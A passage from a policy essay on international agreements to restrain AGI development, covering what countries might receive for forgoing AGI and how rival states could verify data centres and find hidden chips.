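A country that agrees not to build AGI may give up economic growth, military strength and some control over its own future. Unless it fears AI enough to hold back anyway, it will want something in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible rewards into resources for building AI (such as chips and data), access to finished AI systems, and a share of the money AI earns. Other proposals add security guarantees and a vote on how AI develops.

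### What would different countries want?

China would give up the most, because it is the only country besides the United States with companies near the frontier. Access to American models would be new, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were not offered in China as of January 2025, but China has good models of its own. Friedman notes that Chinese policy supports international work on AI safety while insisting on sovereignty and home-grown technology. China would therefore probably care most about an assurance that the United States won't use AGI to dominate it, and about keeping enough chips and expertise to protect itself if that assurance failed.

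Most American allies have less to give up. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the European Union's share of the world's AI compute at about 5% and argues that countries unable to build frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. But a few allies have a lot of bargaining power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or lithography machines from the United States.

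These allies mainly want a supply of AI that Washington can't suddenly cut off. In 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Claude and stopped its deployment because it feared users could bypass its safeguards, as Daniel Kokotajlo recounts in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, urges other countries to negotiate secure access and to make the American AI industry depend on them in turn.

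Most other countries have no AGI programme to give up. They would promise not to host anyone else's, for example by refusing to buy smuggled chips or to rent data centres to companies that want to avoid the rules. The Gulf states could ask for more in return, because they have the money and energy for very large data centres. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended building data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in compute.

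Poorer countries want economic growth, and some protection if AI takes over the low-wage work they now do for richer countries. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* would combine money, technology and training with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7 governments, calls current access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continued service.

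### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

Benefit-sharing gives another country gains from AI without much changing the balance of power, while power-sharing does change it. If an American AI designs a cancer drug, giving China the drug is benefit-sharing. Giving China the model's weights is power-sharing, because China could also use the model to design weapons. Large enough benefits turn into power, since a country could spend a permanent income from AI on its army.

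Benefits may be enough for a country that never expected to build AGI, but a rival that has to close its own programme may demand power. Suppose the United States paid China $500 billion a year to stop its programme while the American one continued. China would be richer, but the United States could stop paying once it had AGI, and China would have no comparable programme to fall back on. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. China would therefore have reason to ask for chips on its own soil, model weights or a veto over the most dangerous projects.

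This problem is much smaller if both countries stop. Under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, the main thing each country gets in return for stopping is that the other stops too.

### How do the offers compare?

The giver will prefer a reward that it can take back and that doesn't help the recipient race toward AGI, while the recipient will prefer one that is hard to take back and easy to check.

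| Offer | Can the giver take it back? | Does it help the recipient race? | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Only future payments | A little, if it can buy chips | Easily |
| Share of AI profits | Yes, by freezing the shares | A little, like cash | Partly, with audited accounts |
| Monitored access to models | Yes, within minutes | Somewhat, if the model can do AI research | Partly, since the owner may keep a better model |
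| Compute for inference in the giver's data centres | Yes | Not much, if the giver monitors it | Yes, by using it |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Only by force or with a remote lock | Yes, unless the chips can't train models | Yes, by counting and testing them |
| Model weights | No | Yes, a great deal | Partly, by testing the model |
| Security guarantee | Yes | Not directly | Not until a crisis |
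| Vote or veto | Yes, if the giver controls the data centres | Only through what it learns | Partly, since secret projects could bypass it |

The offers that are safest for the giver tend to reassure the recipient least. Monitored access is the clearest example. The United States could offer an older model, limit it to medical uses, slow it down or filter its answers. These restrictions all reduce the danger of misuse, but they also make it clear to the recipient that the United States controls the model.

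Security guarantees offered in exchange for disarmament have a poor record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

Sharing some technology protects the giver as well as the recipient. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with China because a collision in orbit would harm both. Sharing AI that detects disease outbreaks could also protect both countries. AI that finds software flaws is a harder case, because the recipient could use it to attack other countries' systems as well as to repair its own.

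### How much would a share of the profits be worth?

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, under which an AI company would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The clause might apply to profits above 1% of the world's economic output, now about $1.2 trillion a year, which is far more than any company has ever earned. The promise costs little today because few companies expect to make that much.

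The windfall clause wasn't designed to pay countries for giving up AGI, so governments would have to make the money conditional on a country keeping the agreement. They would also have to stop companies from hiding profits in subsidiaries.

Forethought proposes that an international AGI project reserve 10% of its shares for countries that agree to stop training frontier models. Half of those shares would be divided equally among the countries, and half by population.

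Suppose the project earns $40 trillion a year, 80,000 Hours' rough figure for the value of automating the whole economy. Suppose also that a quarter of this is profit, all of the profit is paid to shareholders, and every country qualifies. The reserved shares would then pay $1 trillion a year. With 8.3 billion people in 195 countries, each country would get about $2.6 billion plus $60 per inhabitant.

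| Country | Approximate population | Payment a year | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 400,000 | $2.6 billion | $6,500 |
| Malawi | 22 million | $3.9 billion | $180 |
| China | 1.4 billion | $87 billion | $62 |

For Malawi, the payment would be about a third of the average income. For China, it would be less than 0.5% of the economy, and even ten times as much would be only about 4%. A profit share could therefore win over many small or poor countries, but it is unlikely to persuade China to close its AGI programme.

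The payments could also be much smaller. Competition might push AI prices so low that AI companies made little profit, even if their customers gained enormously. A project that spent all its earnings on new data centres would have nothing to pay out.

Plan A expects far more growth than this example assumes. According to Astral Codex Ten, its dividend for Americans starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Paying even $25,000 to everyone on Earth would cost about $208 trillion a year, well above the world's current output. The plan ties the dividend to compute rather than profits, which would avoid the problem of companies reporting no profits.

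### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home under common safety standards, share its benefits and keep dangerous AI away from countries outside the coalition. The title comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to spread civilian nuclear technology.

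Each member could choose the help it needed, such as subsidised models, inference compute, training for local experts or cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. This is a serious threat because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal in which an international organisation would certify countries, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

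O'Keefe wants poorer countries to help write the terms from the start, partly because many of them feel that nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of its promises. The coalition would also have to compete with China, which may offer technology with fewer conditions. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. If China stayed out and made enough of its own chips, the threat of exclusion would be much weaker.

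Forethought's proposal would go further and have a coalition build AGI. Countries that stopped their own frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and the profit share described above.

Their influence would be small. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, but the United States and the other eight founding members would together have 67%. China could buy shares but could not block anything the founders agreed on. The proposal would therefore give America's allies some power, but would offer China mostly a share of the benefits.

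### What does Plan A offer?

Plan A offers China much more power. Because companies would publish their research, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo calls this "a serious concession to China". In exchange, the United States would lock in part of its lead in compute. Kokotajlo is open to changing the terms, as long as both countries still accept the main principles.

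Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth from AI. Astral Codex Ten describes these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and calls their inclusion a nice gesture rather than a necessity. That seems to underrate the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose companies could slow the supply of new chips. Kokotajlo says Plan A would consult such countries from the start, though the plan doesn't settle how much power each would have.

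The smaller countries would also depend on the two large ones to keep their word. A commenter on *AI 2040* argues that whoever holds the power in such a deal can always agree to cut everyone else out.

### A joint US–China laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that neither country will accept a halt. A country that stops building missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but a country that stops building AI also loses the medicines and wealth that AI might have produced. The paper therefore suggests that the two countries build advanced AI together and get it at the same time.

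In a simpler agreement, each country would give the other a copy of its best model. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the country that was behind could catch up at once. But either country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one.

A joint laboratory is meant to remove that temptation by being the best in the world. It would be formed by merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the inference compute roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

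The equal split would be a very large concession by the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75% and China's at 15%, so splitting their combined share equally would leave each country with 45%. With Epoch AI's estimates of 72% and 10%, each would have 41%.

The laboratory also doesn't fully solve the problem of secret models. A government could use what its scientists learned there in a hidden project, which would start from the frontier instead of years behind it. Each country would still need some way to check on the other.

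Goldstein and Salib argue that a joint laboratory could be more careful about safety because neither country would fear falling behind the other. That is plausible, but the laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every private company, and it might end up racing those companies unless the two governments restrained them too.

### Could a country trust the promise?

Promises of reward are hard to make credible because the country that gives up AGI may wait years for the reward. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers binding commitments to share benefits "likely technically infeasible" and suggests looser ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is more hopeful about promises not to abuse a lead, at least while rivals remain unsure that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage would be a lead so large that the United States could break any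 commitment without consequences.

Countries could build trust by exchanging concessions in small steps. China could stop training new models but keep its data centres and research teams, while the United States supplied chips or money every few months. If either country broke the agreement, the other would lose only one instalment. This works less well over time, because a dormant programme falls further behind and the option to restart it becomes less valuable.

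Rivals can also use escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have done what they promised. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an Algerian escrow account at the Bank of England, and Iran released 52 American hostages. That exchange took hours, but an AI agreement would need to run for years. A deposit also wouldn't deter a government that expected AGI to be worth far more.

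Plan A proposes that the United States and China each build new data centres where the other could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. A government that stopped sharing AI's benefits would then risk losing some of its compute.

Joint ownership gives a country that gives up AGI a legal claim and a place inside the project, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on payments. Forethought would also divide the encrypted model weights among the founding members and require two-thirds of them to agree before anyone could use the model. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so each founder would hold a kill switch in case the US government tried to seize the project. These arrangements would protect China only if it got similar rights.

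A good record of keeping promises would help, but the United States and its rivals don't have one. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two nuclear reactors. An international consortium never finished the reactors, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. China has also seen the United States leave the Iran nuclear deal, and approve sales of H200 chips one year and tighten chip controls the next. If the United States kept a modest promise for several years, such as supplying medical AI, that might persuade other countries more than an ambitious treaty would.

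### Could sharing make the danger worse?

Technology given for peaceful purposes can help the recipient build what the agreement forbids. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear device in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. O'Keefe warns that a country could similarly take shared compute or model weights and then leave the agreement.

Sharing technology can also make a race more attractive to the country that is behind. In the earlier example of a leader and a laggard, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the laggard won a race 20% of the time and had an expected payoff of about 22. If shared technology raised its chance of winning to 50%, its expected payoff would rise to 44, and it would have reason to reject a deal worth 30 that it would previously have accepted. Dennis and colleagues report that this effect appears in some formal models of AI competition.

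Rewards may encourage countries to start AGI programmes so that others will pay them to stop. Paying every country that complies, as Forethought suggests, reduces this incentive, though countries with larger programmes could still hold out for more.

Giving away the products of AI, such as vaccines or cheap electricity, is much safer than giving away chips or model weights. But these products also give a rival less power than chips or weights do, so they may not be enough for China.

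### Would voters pay a rival?

In the profit-sharing example, China would get $87 billion a year, more than the roughly $70 billion the United States spent on all foreign aid in 2023. American voters might well object, particularly if AI had taken their jobs. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing benefits with a competitor to face greater political and security obstacles than sharing them with other countries.

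Voters in third countries might object too. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadians letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily destroy them there. thezvi doesn't consider this an especially hard part of the plan, provided Canada gains enough economically. Money might persuade some towns to accept data centres, but it would be harder to persuade people to live beside ones that the United States might attack.

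Politicians may find it easier to offer things that don't appear in a budget, such as looser export controls or open research, but these are also the offers most likely to help a rival build AGI.

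## How could each side check the other's declared data centres?

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), each side would have to confirm that a data centre's declared work is real and permitted, that the data centre does no other work, and that nobody has hidden more chips elsewhere. Finding hidden chips is mainly a job for intelligence agencies. At a declared site, inspectors already know where the chips are, and the hard part is learning enough about the work without learning the owner's secrets.

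### From the factory to the data centre

Tracking would start at the factories of TSMC and SMIC, where inspectors could enter each finished chip's serial number, buyer and destination in a register. Every later owner would have to keep the register up to date.

When a shipment arrives, inspectors would compare the serial numbers with the register, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately because it requires access but no new technology. They propose tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

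A chip could also report its location by sending signed replies to servers in several known places. The time each reply took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A few servers could show that a chip sold to Brazil wasn't in China, but not which building it was in, and an army might prefer that imprecision. But the method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a rival could rely on it.

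The register would also have to track chips after delivery, because hardware in a large data centre often fails. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day at that rate. Technicians would constantly carry parts in and out, and inspectors would need to account for each part.

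### What do inspectors need to know?

A halt like the one MIRI proposes would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training on the same chips. The two differ in ways an outsider might measure. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and repeatedly exchange updates to its weights. In inference, each group of chips runs its own copy of a finished model, takes in short questions and sends out short answers.

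An inspector who could read everything could easily tell them apart, but no government would let a rival read its weights, code and users' messages. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in older arms control. An article in War on the Rocks adds that withholding information leaves doubts, which opponents at home can use to demand more checks. Most methods for AI are meant to reduce the conflict by giving inspectors only a narrow result, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer.

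### Inspectors and cameras

Several of the other methods depend on people guarding the building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete scheme, proposes that cameras or guards record who enters a data centre and which machines they touch. Sensors would monitor for unusual radio signals or sound and send inspectors only an alarm. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen cables and devices, and send some of them to a laboratory for closer study.

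On-site inspection is the most familiar method, since the IAEA already uses seals and cameras at nuclear sites. It needs staff and access but little research. Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that visits cause less alarm.

Inspectors can confirm that 10,000 chips are in a room, but they can't see what the chips are calculating. Interviews with staff might help. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower schemes relatively simple to set up, but the value of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

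### Power and network measurements

A power meter reveals little about the work inside a data centre, which makes it easy for the owner to accept but limits what an inspector can learn. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes a meter whose readings nobody can falsify. Even then, the inspector sees only a total that combines the number of operations, the energy each one takes and the power that the machines use for everything else, all of which the owner controls.

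Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts, and its declared work accounts for eight of them. The other two might be overhead, or they might power 2,000 chips doing undeclared work. Running at half their maximum rate, 2,000 H100s would reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of the power, the remaining 1% could run enough chips to reach the limit in about four months. A power meter could therefore help to enforce a loose limit on training but would work poorly for a strict one.

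Measurements from the chips themselves are more informative. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of recent research describes a classifier that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, and a way to build classifiers for disguised training. A rival would want to take these measurements with its own sealed sensors, because the owner controls the data the chips report. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of classification to be difficult if a government tries to defeat it, but easier if inspectors can briefly see the code and collect labelled examples.

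Inspectors could also keep a record of the data that enters and leaves. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of the passing data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the owner would store the data. When inspectors picked a hash, the owner would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. The inspectors would learn whether the data passed the check but would not see it.

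The design uses optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that copy the light in a fibre, so that each side can see what the other's equipment sends. Neither country would therefore have to trust a processor made by the other, and a data centre's owner could confirm that inspectors were getting only hashes.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Other groups have built simpler network taps, but in June 2026 this design still needed testing on real hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Commercial equipment already does similar work at much higher speeds, so engineering can probably close this gap. A more basic limitation is that hidden work can still go on inside the data centre. The device only makes the results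 hard to take out, and only if the guards have made sure there is no other way out.

### Controls built into chips

Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which protects data during use and lets the chip issue a signed statement about the code it ran. Two governments could agree on a test, run it on a secret model and see only the score. Harack and colleagues think this could spread quickly because the chips already exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that the feature probably isn't secure against every attack a state could mount.

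New features designed for verification would take longer. Harack and colleagues estimate that chips with such features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part, and each would have to convince the rival government that it hadn't added anything else to its chips. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. *A system overview* notes that nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It recommends that researchers largely stop trying to do this for AI processors.

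Engineers could instead lock an ordinary AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small, secure processor that monitors it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. If chips proved too insecure to adapt, their owners would have to replace them, which would cost about $68 billion for China's roughly two million H100-equivalents at the H100's launch price. The UN board found no consensus on whether controls built into hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic expert estimate was that they could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it couldn't be done.

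### Limits on data flow between racks

Data centres keep chips in cabinets called racks, which may hold 72 chips each. Chips within a rack need very fast connections for both training and inference. Racks that run separate copies of a finished model exchange little data, while racks that train a model together exchange huge updates. An agreement could therefore allow fast connections within each rack but only slow ones between racks.

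Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate that a rack of 72 chips running a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would send and receive about 1.4 megabytes a second, while training would need roughly 100 gigabytes a second.

Suppose inspectors set the limit at 10 megabytes a second per rack, about seven times what inference needs in this estimate. Sending a one-terabyte update would then take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Ordinary training exchanges an update of that size about every 10 seconds, so it would run about 10,000 times slower. Methods that send smaller updates less often would slow down much less, and researchers keep improving them.

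Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four Nvidia A100 chips in two connected machines. Training produced between one and three gigabytes of traffic a second between the machines, while answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation, the most demanding inference they tried, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, below their proposed limit of one megabyte a second. They also tried a training method designed for slow connections. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange caused a burst of at least 150 megabytes a second, which their monitor could easily detect.

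The software took a couple of person-weeks to set up and needed no new hardware. But it runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could falsify the readings. That makes it useful in its present form for a company that wants to show good faith, but not for two rival governments. A treaty would need physical limits that inspectors could examine.

The test was also very small, using only four chips. The method works best against the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes. Most of that work is inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether the limits would prevent this kind of training. This is a serious gap, because DeepSeek-R1 got much of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning. Training that fits inside a single rack would also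 escape the limits.

The limit would also slow down honest users, because loading a one-terabyte model onto a rack would take the same 28 hours as sending an update. Inspectors would need to allow faster transfers from a server that held only approved models.

### Memory wipes

If inspectors regularly erased a rack's memory and reloaded an approved model, they would destroy any training progress the rack hadn't already sent elsewhere. If the rack's data flow were also limited to 10 megabytes a second, it could send only 864 gigabytes a day, so a daily wipe would destroy a one-terabyte update before the rack finished sending it.

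The inspectors also need proof that the owner has erased the memory. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, a report on experiments in 2026, describes a way to get it. Inspectors send a starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough new numbers to fill its memory. Inspectors then ask for the numbers stored at randomly chosen places. The machine has about a millisecond to reply, which is too little time to recalculate a missing number. If it keeps answering correctly, its memory must hold almost nothing but the inspectors' numbers.

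The engineers first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. They then tested the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and used the results to estimate that a full wipe of a newer system, the GB200, would take about 24 hours. Almost all of that time would be spent writing to disks, because a GB200 system has 15 terabytes of disk and the one-terabyte disk they tested averaged only about 160 megabytes a second, far below its advertised 4,000. A wipe that skipped the disks would take about 43 minutes.

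A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of a data centre's working time, while a 24-hour wipe once a week would take up 14%. Keeping disks out of the racks would therefore make this method far more practical, and Amodo Design plans to study data centres built that way. However, both wipe times are estimates from smaller tests, and the engineers still have to deal with the memory in network switches and the small part that holds a machine's basic software.

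### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors could check declared work by redoing some of it. If a data centre says that a model gave a certain answer to a question, a second computer can run the same model on the same question, and the answers should match. The hashes from the network device would stop the owner from changing the record after learning which answers the inspectors had picked.

The inspectors need to repeat very little of the work. If they check a random share s of the outputs, the chance that they miss all n false ones is (1 − s)ⁿ.

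| Share checked | 100 false outputs | 1,000 false outputs | 10,000 false outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

Checking one output in a thousand would probably miss someone who falsified 100 outputs, but would almost certainly catch someone who falsified 10,000. Large-scale cheating is therefore much easier to catch than small-scale cheating, which suits an agreement about frontier training. Cankaya and colleagues similarly calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a problem if 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. Both calculations assume that a false output always fails the check.

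Rounding complicates that assumption. AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, and the order of the calculations can slightly change the result, so an honest re-run may give a different answer. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a dishonest owner could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in less than three days.

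Better software may solve this. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduces every rounding step of an AI chip on an ordinary processor. It concludes that an inspector who knows certain settings can exactly repeat the results of modern inference software. DeepSeek has published software that makes its V4 model's results repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. Inspectors could then insist on an exact match.

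The second computer needs access to the owner's weights and users' questions, so its location matters. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard, and from which neither can take data. *A system overview* proposes keeping the data inside the owner's building. Each country would run the check there on its own equipment, and a result would come out only if the two checks agreed.

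A matching answer shows that the declared program ran, but that program might be training a model. One solution is to allow only approved models and programs. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes another, which is to limit how much data and computing each output can depend on. Anyone with the finished model can reproduce an answer from a short input and a small amount of computing. A million tokens, the fragments of words that models read, take up about two megabytes, while a training run on a trillion tokens depends on a million times as much data. An inspector could therefore enforce the limit without asking what the outputs were about. The paper argues that no data centre could pass such a check while training a frontier model, even with algorithms designed to pass it.

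Some checks will fail by accident. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and inspection software can have bugs. *A system overview* points out that an owner could blame real violations on malfunctions, while an inspector who treated every malfunction as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. The two countries would need to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on what happens when errors exceed it.

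### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A company could use one to prove that an answer came from an approved model without showing anybody the weights. The inspector would check the proof mathematically, without needing a copy of the model or a neutral data centre.

However, producing a proof takes vastly more computing than the original work. Random sampling would reduce the computing needed, since the owner would have to prove only the few outputs that inspectors picked. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) takes this approach with models of up to 70 billion weights, about a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Its method has gaps that would matter in a treaty. The paper doesn't show that every calculation its test accepts would give the same answer. The proof also covers a standardised version of the calculation, so it isn't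 evidence that the original chips did the work.

Proving facts about training is harder, but Plan A would need it because the plan allows training up to a ceiling. Current rules based on training compute rely on companies to report their own figures. Earlier analyses judged zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for frontier training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) disputes that they are impractical. Still, an agreement signed in the next year or two would probably have to start with re-running, and could switch to proofs once they required little enough computation.

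### What would it cost, and when could it be ready?

By one estimate, verification would add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. For a site with 100,000 H100s, the chips alone would cost $3.4 billion at their launch price, so verification would add at least $3.4 million to $34 million. *A system overview* sets a looser target of less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, on the grounds that governments and companies are likely to resist anything more expensive. Old data centres could cost more to adapt, and these percentages may leave out lost working time. Even so, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for two governments that want an agreement.

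Time is a bigger problem. Harack and colleagues conclude that countries can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They think engineers could design, build and install add-on devices in as little as several months. That seems optimistic for devices that must withstand a hostile government, since most of the 2026 designs are still papers or small prototypes. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect a determined state could get round the technical checks until researchers have made substantial progress.

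Inspectors wouldn't need any single method to be perfect. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape all three only one time in eight. That figure holds only if the checks are independent, but several of them rely on the same guards and cameras.

### Switching the chips off

If an agreement came before these methods were ready, the two countries could switch off the chips they couldn't monitor. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace missing technology, and this is the simplest case. Inspectors would disconnect the power and network cables, seal the racks and leave cameras running. Power meters are a weak tool in a working data centre, but they would work very well here because any significant power use would be a violation.

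If H100s stay useful for five years, switching off a data centre with 100,000 of them would waste about $680 million worth of chips each year, not counting the building or the lost business. People would also lose existing AI services, which Scher and colleagues want to preserve during a halt. Governments could keep some of these services running by leaving a few closely watched data centres on and switching off the rest.

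The United States would bear most of this burden, since it has about seven times as much AI compute as China. American officials would therefore see the same rule for both countries as very unequal. American negotiators might prefer to let each country keep the same share of its chips running, which would preserve the American lead, while China could ask that both countries run the same number of chips.

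## Could a secret AGI project be found?

Inspections of declared data centres would not reveal undeclared chips at other sites. Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA before 1991 by using undeclared facilities, and an AI agreement could fail in the same way. On present evidence, the United States or China would probably find a secret site with 100,000 H100s but could easily miss one with 1,000.

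### Three enforcement tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks for governments: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored data centres, and finding existing chips that are hidden. For each task, they ask how small a group of chips can become before enforcement stops working.

Two of the tasks have a fallback that works for projects of almost any size. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can cut its power. If governments can't track new chips, they can halt production at the few factories that make them. Factories for frontier chips are too large and complex to build in secret today. Even if simpler factories could one day make dangerous chips, those factories would be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

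No other measure can make up for a failure to find hidden chips, because nobody can switch off a data centre without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less compute. Existing proposals give detection less attention than the monitoring of known chips. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include none of the detection methods they list.

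If governments track every new chip from the factory, they need to search thoroughly for existing chips only once, when the agreement starts. A cheating country couldn't easily add to its hidden stock after that, so the size of a secret project would depend largely on how many chips inspectors missed at the start.

### What does a data centre look like from outside?

Satellites are the most useful tool for rivals searching each other's territory because they can be used without permission. Aircraft would capture more detail, but a country can close its airspace to them. Searching electricity records requires help from the power companies.

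A data centre differs from other buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat. At that size the owner normally installs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, even though the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

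A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hotels, hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, with outdoor cooling units like those of a shop or office.

The table shows how long each site would take to reach two proposed limits on training, if its chips ran at half their maximum rate.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
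|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites could therefore help a lot in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, since a site too small to stand out would need more than three years to reach it. They would help much less with the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in 12 days.

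A project could breach the lower limit without getting close to AGI. The largest training run known in 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would take more than a year and a half to repeat it, even if they ran none of the experiments that a new model requires. With today's methods, a project small enough to avoid detection by satellite would probably fall far behind the frontier.

Electricity use is a weaker clue. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 had more than 0.1 megawatts. Visiting 1,325 sites in a year would take fewer than four inspections a day, but visiting 30,000 would take more than 80. These figures leave out other buildings that use power around the clock, such as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has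 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

Other methods work better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even if the equipment is underground, but somebody has to place them near the site. Intercepted internet traffic may reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre. An employee who talks could be more useful than any of these methods, particularly for a small site.

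### How good is the evidence?

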